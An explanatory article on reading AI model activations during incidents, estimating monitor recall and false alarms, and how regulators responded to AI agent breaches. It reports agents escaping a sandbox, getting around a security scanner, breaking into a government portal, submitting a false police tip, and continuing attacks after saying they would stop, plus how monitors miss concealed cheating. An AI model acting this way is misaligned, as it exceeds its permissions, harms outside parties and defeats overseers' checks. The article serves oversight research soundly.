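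Share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score applies to a description as a whole and does not show that any particular sentence in it is true.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on examples. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. These matter here because the verbaliser learned how to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

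Nobody can look up what an activation means, so the researchers tested NLAs indirectly. Some tests used information that the activations were expected to contain. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved on these tests during training, though its score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

In a more relevant set of experiments, the researchers checked whether NLAs could detect that a model suspected it was being tested when it didn't write so. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. In real coding sessions by Anthropic staff, they counted 2 of 50, both from sessions about designing evaluations. The share of responses counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered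 the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

These results are good evidence that NLAs respond to something like suspicion of a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. NLAs can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a blackmail scenario, they detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it, and even tokens right beside a written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention any.

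In another test, AI auditors tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

NLA descriptions can also be false. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the text. False claims of this kind were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An investigator can check a quotation against the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's thoughts this way.

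An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers found it impractical to cover more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Describing every token of a three-million-token run at just one layer would produce 1.5 billion tokens of text. Investigators therefore have to choose which passages to examine, and their choice can favor what they expect to find.

### The template lens

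The template lens, or T-lens, scores how close an activation is to the typical activation before a particular word. To build a template for "perhaps", researchers average the model's activations at the points in a large body of text where "perhaps" comes next. They then compare an activation from the incident with that average. A close match suggests the model was in a state that often leads to "perhaps", even if it wrote something else.

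The template lens is one of many tools called lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that people can partly interpret, usually a set of likely words. The template lens has far fewer published tests than NLAs, so most of the evidence about how lenses fail comes from other lenses.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a related method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false positives. Another post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, tested the lens on a small, old model and found that a lens can score well by predicting common tokens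 such as commas. Because "probably" and "perhaps" are also common words, a raw score for doubt means little until someone compares it with the score in similar text where there is no reason to expect doubt.

### Readings from the Claude incidents

Anthropic investigated the incidents mainly by reading what the models did and wrote, and used NLAs and the template lens to compare this with the models' activations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had doubts about the simulation that it left out of its reasoning. The table also includes the unreleased research model. In most of its answers, that model had told investigators it would not attack a real target, and it then usually carried on.

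| Signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description indicating "this is real" while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| T-lens match for words of doubt in Mythos 5's sentences about a simulation | 11.6% of tokens | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA description of rationalising in Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
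| The same, where the research model said it would stop but continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop |

The 19% is the most striking figure, but it needs a comparison. Investigators could run the same NLA on an exercise that was simulated and count how often it describes things as real. They would expect about 5 of the 44 signals anyway if that happened in 2% of comparable actions, and about 35 if it happened in 15%.

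A high rate is quite possible even in a genuine simulation, because "real" has more than one meaning. When Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, the NLA description mentioned that a real Stripe page had loaded. That could mean that the page belonged to the actual company, or only that it was a working page, not an error message. Another description called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded", but a player in a game might say the same of a wallet containing game money.

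Reading more tokens also raises the chance of a false signal. Suppose an NLA wrongly describes something as real at 1% of tokens, independently, and investigators read 20 tokens for each action. The chance of at least one false signal per action is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, but a tool that is right at 99% of tokens could produce a figure close to Anthropic's in this way.

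The template lens result does have a control, but the difference is small. About 116 of every 1,000 tokens matched words of doubt, compared with 82 in the control. A match also doesn't show what the doubt was about. When Mythos 5 wondered what services a simulated internet might offer, it could have been quite sure that the internet was simulated and unsure only about the services.

Anthropic set a stricter standard for rationalisation. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the answer only if at least three runs each found the signal at ten or more tokens. This should remove many one-off fabrications, but it doesn't help if the NLA makes the same mistake every time.

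These descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic itself pointed out the innocent reading. In these answers, Mythos 5 was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. An NLA could produce such a phrase merely by restating the text, whether or not the model believed the argument.

The control for the research model does not settle this. Answers in which the model agreed to stop contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only restated the text would find no rationalisation in them either. The control group may also have been small. The model said it would not proceed in 225 answers but went on in 210 of them, leaving 15. If those 15 were the whole control group, and the true rate was the same 10 in 210, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding no rationalisation. A better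 comparison would use answers in which a model correctly argues that its environment is simulated and then continues.

Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, and both suggest that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. But the tools use activations from the same passages, so they could go wrong in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own and said they only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It also said it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

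The research model's activations gave little sign of hidden doubt. At one point, the model kept constructing reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. Otherwise, Anthropic found no evidence in the model's original reasoning that it had withheld uncertainty or secretly thought the environment was real. This makes the findings for Mythos 5 slightly more interesting, since the tools do not indicate unspoken doubt in every model that attacks a real system.

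### Representing something and believing it

Even a perfectly accurate reading of a model's activations would not establish what the model believed. If Mythos 5's activations did contain "this is real" at all 44 actions, the model could still have represented that idea without believing it, just as someone can understand a rumour and reject it. It might also have to represent what is real in order to write that something is not. And because activations carry information about whatever the model has just read, a genuine security certificate could leave a trace of "genuine" that the model never used.

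*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes interpretability research (the study of what happens inside models) that decodes the information stored in a model's activations from research that locates the inputs or components responsible for a particular output. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5 decode stored information. A claim that the model knew its target was real and attacked anyway also requires some evidence of which inputs or components were responsible for the attack.

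Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can report and reason with some of its internal representations, but that a much larger volume of its processing is automatic. A "real" signal confined to the automatic processing might therefore never have reached the process that chose the next action.

The timing of a signal can help show whether it influenced what the model did. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Similarly, a signal that appears only after Mythos 5 has chosen an action can't have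 influenced the choice.

A stronger test is to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. The same researchers used a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but NLA descriptions of its activations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one. The edit concerned only the reward, so it could not have worked just by adding the idea of odd numbers to the activations.

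For Mythos 5, investigators could take an activation from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, change "real" to "simulated" in the description, and run the model from there many times. They would also make the opposite edit and, as a control, a random change of the same size. If removing the signal changed nothing, including the model's answers about possible harm, the signal probably had no effect on what the model did or said. If strengthening it made the model stop, that would show that the model can act on such a representation and suggest that the original one was too weak or too isolated to have that effect. Anthropic's findings about the activations include no such experiment.

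This experiment would be hard to get right. The behaviour in the odd-number test depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time. As with edited transcripts, a failure to change Mythos 5's behaviour could mean only that the edit was poor.

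The reruns already provide some indirect evidence of what the model believed. Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route when one added line stated that the host was on the live internet. If it had already firmly believed this, the line should have made little difference. The 44 signals are thus more likely to reflect a passing or partial recognition than a settled belief. The model may also have held the belief but been able to ignore it until someone put it in writing. That would be a strange sort of belief on Dennett's account, which identifies beliefs by patterns across many situations, but a safety team would still want to know about it.

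### Activations in everyday monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team has nonetheless moved towards this kind of work. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted its main effort from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include catching misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

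According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is compatible with Anthropic's caution about the incidents, because monitoring can be useful at error rates that would be too high for an investigation. If one flag in five is right, reviewers who check all five against the transcript may still catch something that the written reasoning concealed, but an investigator who relied on the same signal to say what a model knew would be wrong four times out of five.

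## What counts of incidents, and their absence, can show

Published counts of misbehavior by AI agents differ widely. METR's catalogue had 44 incidents in June 2026. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, counted 698 in five months of posts on X. Reward Hacking in the Wild's online collection of users' complaints, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607.

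These totals don't show how often agents misbehave. Working that out also requires the number of runs searched, the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) and the rule for deciding what to include. The inclusion rule alone can change a total enormously. METR picked only the most interesting cases of cheating from its own evaluations. The online collection, which describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events", includes "overeagerness", a label on 43% of its entries. It rates 41% of all entries as having caused no real damage.

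### False alarms

When real cases are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and one of them contains a real attempt at a misaligned action. Its monitor has 80% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent transcripts. (These numbers are invented.)

Real attempts flagged, on average: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

False alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are real: 0.8 ÷ 1,000.8 ≈ 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250

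If the same million transcripts contained 1,000 real attempts, the monitor would catch about 800 and still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 44% of its flags would be real attempts. That share is higher only because real attempts are more common.

The company could try to estimate the number of real attempts by subtracting the false alarms it expects from the total number of flags. This works when there are 1,000 attempts but not when there is only one. If the false alarm rate is 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the monitor will raise 100 more flags than expected, which would make a single real attempt impossible to detect from the count.

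A second review removes many false alarms. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the monitor and made its mistakes independently, it would on average pass on one false alarm and 0.64 real attempts. The flags would be far more useful, but overall recall would fall from 80% to 64%. Two AI reviewers may also make the same mistake, for instance if the agent's reasoning persuades both of them that nothing is wrong.

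OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a November 2026 study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs. They also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of their flags were correct. If reward hacking were a hundred times rarer, the same error rates would produce at least 3,000 false alarms for every 20 real catches, and fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor's flags will be as reliable in ordinary use as they were in a test where reward hacking was common.

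### What an empty search can rule out

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common a behaviour is. Let p be the share of transcripts that contain an attempt, r the monitor's recall and n the number of transcripts. The chance of finding an attempt in any one transcript is p × r, so the chance of finding none in all n is (1 − p × r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−n × p × r) when attempts are rare. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a search would come up empty only 5% of the time:

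e^(−n × p × r) = 0.05

n × p × r ≈ 3

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × r)

For a million transcripts and 50% recall, the limit is 3 ÷ 500,000, or six attempts per million transcripts. The company could fairly report that attempts are probably no more common than that, but it could not claim that there were none.

| Recall | Upper limit after an empty search of a million transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million |
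| 50% | 6 per million |
| 10% | 30 per million |
| 1% | 300 per million |
| Unknown | No limit |

The formula must use the monitor's recall for the behaviour in question. Suppose tests show that a monitor catches 80% of attempts that agents make no effort to hide. If it finds none in a million transcripts, the rate of such attempts is at most about four per million. If the monitor catches only 1% of concealed attempts, there could still be 300 of those per million. If its recall for concealed attempts is unknown, that recall could be close to zero, and the search sets no useful limit on them. Searching more transcripts doesn't solve this problem, because a monitor that never catches a behaviour will find nothing however many transcripts it searches.

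The formula is also valid only if runs are independent, and they aren't when agents can influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

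Suppose the million transcripts came from 1,000 groups of 1,000 agents, and that in each group either every agent cheats or none does. The company has then observed only 1,000 independent cases. Even if its monitor would detect every cheating group, the upper limit is 3 groups in 1,000, or 3,000 agents per million. For the same reason, the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as about 700, the number of agents that took part.

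### How developers estimate recall

To measure a monitor's recall, researchers need cases where they already know whether the agent cheated. They can create such cases by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants them in a set of command-line tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. Researchers can also collect real examples. UK AISI tested its monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand and estimated how many the monitor missed. It still treats its published rates as lower bounds.

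OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. The combination is sensible, but the tests cover only incidents that someone noticed and attacks that someone thought of. In the study OpenTools describes, the AI models caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, but every example was synthetic, and real sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch.

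An earlier OpenAI monitor, which reviewed the company's internal coding agents, flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some that nobody had reported, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. This is good evidence that the monitor catches more than employee reports do, but much weaker evidence that it catches concealed misbehaviour, because the comparison included only cases that an employee had noticed.

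Comparing the incidents a monitor finds with those employees find can help estimate how many the monitor missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents, employees find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the employees' incidents, so if the searches are independent, it found about half of all incidents, and the total is about 80. If all 20 of the employees' incidents were on the monitor's list, the same calculation would suggest that the monitor had missed nothing. But both searches are more likely to find blatant incidents than well-hidden ones, so the method will underestimate how many the monitor missed.

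A company can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts its monitor did not flag. This works for common behaviour but takes an impractical amount of reading for rare behaviour. Even if people read 10,000 unflagged transcripts without making a mistake and found nothing, there could still be 300 missed attempts per million.

OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, and no real conversation triggered its highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the monitor misses. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet measure this confidently in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests, IT Brief Australia reported. Taking 10 million runs as a round number, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour would be 0.3 per million if the monitor caught every case,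 but 30 per million if it caught only 1%.

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so dividing 1,000 by the number of runs would not give the alert rate in ordinary work.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about 21 per million runs. A rate based on so few incidents is uncertain. Even if the search missed nothing and the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 62 incidents per million runs.

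Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth incident. A better monitor would not have found it in July, because the search didn't include those transcripts. An investigation's overall recall is the share of relevant transcripts it covers multiplied by the share of cases it recognises in them. If a search covers 90% of the relevant transcripts and its monitor has 80% recall, it will catch 72% of cases.

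Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training runs, many evaluations unrelated to security, and logs from agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

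Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where a model may have had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, not because Claude had become safer. The July figure is more useful to someone planning another security test, though it should not be applied to tests where the internet is properly disconnected.

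The larger scan is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar intrusions in the records it searched. Web addresses are useful search targets because a model that uses the internet will usually leave some in its transcript, whatever it writes about its intentions. The scan also found all four known incidents again. If its recall for such cases were below about 47%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). However, Anthropic knew about these incidents when it designed the scan, so finding them was an easier test than finding new ones.

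The scan might have missed an agent that sabotaged a piece of code or lied about a result without going online. The finding of "no others of similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out less severe cases. What a scan finds also depends on the monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the safeguards designed for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had misled one monitor. If a search with that monitor found nothing, that would be poor evidence that no other model had attacked a real system while insisting it was fake.

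### Rates from staged tests and from real use

Many published rates come from staged tests, in which researchers put a model in a situation where it might misbehave and count how often it does. Real-use rates describe how often misbehaviour happens across everything people ask the model to do. The two are related by a simple calculation:

Rate in real use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

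Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs of a staged test, and a similar situation arises in one of every 100,000 real tasks. That one situation would produce three cases per million tasks. A better model that misbehaves only 3% of the time would produce six per million if people gave it twenty times as many tasks of that kind. Its developer could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in testing while the number of cases per million doubled. (These numbers are invented too.)

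Staged tests can produce alarming rates of harmful actions. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs of Anthropic's simulated exercises. Those exercises had no permitted solution, so there is no reason to expect a similar rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is closer to real work. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but this result is hard to interpret without the number of flags. A drop from 2,000 to 1,000 would be strong evidence of improvement, while a drop from 2 to 1 would be almost no evidence.

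Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A model could therefore have done well on every existing test and still behaved badly in that situation.

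Monitoring real use can uncover situations nobody thought to test, but it can't easily show how a model would behave in situations that haven't arisen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore treats fixed tests, monitoring of training and deployment, and adversarial audits as separate kinds of measurement with different weaknesses.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the broadest recent comparison of staged cheating rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows some of the results:

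| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

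The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be noise, but small differences mean little. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 and says that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would represent a single run.

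Running each scenario many times doesn't make up for having only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would have an overall cheating rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. The first model has a specific weakness that its developer might be able to fix, whereas the second could cheat on almost anything.

The denominator is also easy to misreport. Faisal describes Astra as cheating in 0.8% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's figure is a share of runs. A rate of 0.8% of scenarios would amount to a fifth of one scenario.

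Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. An agent might do this knowingly or because it never checked who was using the file, so the cheating rates do not measure misaligned action in the strict sense.

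The US standards agency NIST also warns readers not to treat its figures on cheating as absolute claims about any model. It had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found in old test records, which removes false alarms but does not find cases the tool missed.

A steady rate of cheating can also hide a growing problem. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm, and cheat in ways harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. If the true rate doubles from 10% to 20% while the monitor's recall halves from 80% to 40%, the measured rate stays at 8%.

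### Incidents reported by users

Companies rarely publish enough about real use for outsiders to calculate rates. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for evidence that didn't depend on the companies. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or alarm and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

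| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that an inexpensive AI model judged might describe an incident | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates and known experiments | 698 |

A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with an innocent explanation less likely than a worrying one. The evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have left 182. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the incidents "scheming-related" because misaligned behaviour could qualify even if the agent hid nothing.

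Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another incident, an agent deleted the systems behind a live service, along with two and a half years of students' work. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse.

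To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Claude's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. This supports the scoring of posts that reached Claude, but it doesn't show how many real incidents the cheaper model discarded among the other 3.2 million posts, or how many incidents nobody posted about.

A screenshot can also be fake, or leave out an instruction that explains the agent's behaviour. The researchers told Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and likely mistakes, but they accept that some reports may be false. Their results are strong evidence that several behaviours seen in experiments also happen in real use, but poor evidence of how common those behaviours are.

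The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the initial screening increased 1.7-fold and posts expressing negative reactions to AI increased 1.3-fold. Growth in general discussion therefore can't explain the whole increase in incidents, and statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation.

The monthly count depends on how many tasks people give to agents, how often agents misbehave, how often users notice and post evidence, and how many of those posts the search finds. If people had used agents twice as much and been 2.45 times as likely to post a screenshot of each incident, the count would have risen 4.9 times with no change in how agents behaved. One widely shared story could prompt more users to post their own cases. Removing duplicates would not correct for this, because the new posts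 would describe different incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect changes in models' behaviour, greater use of agents, or more attention to good evidence. Their data can't separate these explanations because neither of their comparison figures measures how much people used agents. A developer could do better by dividing the number of incidents in its own logs each month by the number of agent runs, as long as it kept the same monitor and inclusion rule. The developer would also catch some cases that users can't report, since someone whose agent has deceived them has no reason to post about it.

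## What policymakers and the public can conclude from the logs

Governments and companies can respond to most AI incidents without knowing why the model acted as it did. If an agent has broken into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know about the break-in quickly, regardless of whether the agent was scheming or believed it was in a simulation. The table lists five possible decisions and the evidence each one requires.

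| Decision | Evidence needed | Does it depend on the model's motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a victim | Good reason to think an agent entered or changed someone else's system, with the time and the system involved | No |
| Pause a model | One serious unauthorised action, or repeated smaller ones, that current safeguards might not stop next time | No, though the cause affects what to fix before restarting |
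| Fine a developer for weak safeguards | What the law required, which safeguards the developer had, and what it knew about their weaknesses | No |
| Require audits | Signs that the developer missed or withheld incidents, or that outsiders can't check its account | No |
| Conclude that a model has goals of its own | The same aim in many different situations, including ones where it gets in the way of the assigned task, with rival explanations tested by experiment | Yes |

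To fine a developer, a regulator may have to prove what people at the company knew. If managers learned in May that agents could get out of a test environment and did nothing about it until July, the managers' emails and the monitor's earlier flags would be the important evidence, and the agents' reasoning would matter much less.

The last decision needs far more evidence than the record of one incident. The billing agent that copied two hundred invoices showed no sign of having a goal beyond getting a test to pass. If it also copied customer data during dozens of unrelated jobs, and kept doing so when the copying slowed those jobs down, investigators would have some reason to suspect that it had a goal of its own.

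*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the worst current cases in a grey zone between accidental harm and lasting malign goals. Models in staged tests have used blackmail and sabotage to get something done, but no study has shown that a released model has a lasting aim of undermining human control. The article nonetheless recommends limiting agents' permissions, requiring human approval for consequential actions and preserving audit logs. A government could adopt all three measures without first determining whether models have malign goals.

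### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an internal model offline because of how it behaved during limited use by staff. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used its method.

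In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the scanner and wrote about doing so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

The model's state of mind seems to have differed between the two cases. Conflicting instructions may partly explain the GitHub submission, though neither set of instructions allowed the model to break out of its sandbox. In the scanner case, the model plainly knew that it was evading a control. Both actions showed that the existing safeguards were too weak, so OpenAI didn't have to decide how blameworthy either one was before pausing the model.

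The cause mattered more when OpenAI was fixing the model. The company found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. Better retention would not have prevented the scanner case, however, because the model had identified the restriction and worked around it. The live monitor that OpenAI added could interrupt both kinds of behaviour.

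OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account. The episode caused none of the harms that current laws require companies to report, so the public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

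The account also stated that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. By the same day, the company had linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the reassurance concerned only staff use of one model and the attack took place during a security test. But a legislator who took the reassurance to cover all of OpenAI's agents would have been mistaken.

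### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It broke in after failing to get non-public data from another government body, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

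| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
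| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with Sam Altman. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese said the way OpenAI had notified the government was unacceptable and that it had taken "way too long".

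The email arrived 83 days after the breach. OpenAI needed up to 54 of those days to find and document the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may still have been checking details, but it already had a record of an intrusion into a named government system, and the agency did not need to know why the agent had broken in. OpenAI could have notified the agency earlier and said that it was still investigating.

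The government had its own delays, and it seems to have depended heavily on OpenAI for the facts. Its agencies had not detected the breach. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI had told Services Australia that it found no evidence the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the government also said no personal information was involved. The portal's own access logs would be the natural way to check these statements.

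The authorities acted without establishing a motive. They closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems and began an inquiry, which will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. According to Information Age, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for AI safety legislation planned for 2027. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles accepted that the information was "not particularly sensitive", but objected that the agent had gone past a barrier without anyone asking it to. The log can support that objection whatever the agent believed.

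### The disclosures of October 2026

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for instance, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

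The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall effect of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their complaint, like Australia's, was about the company. Detectives who receive a false lead need to know it is false, whether the model was lying, playing a role or filling in a form to complete a task.

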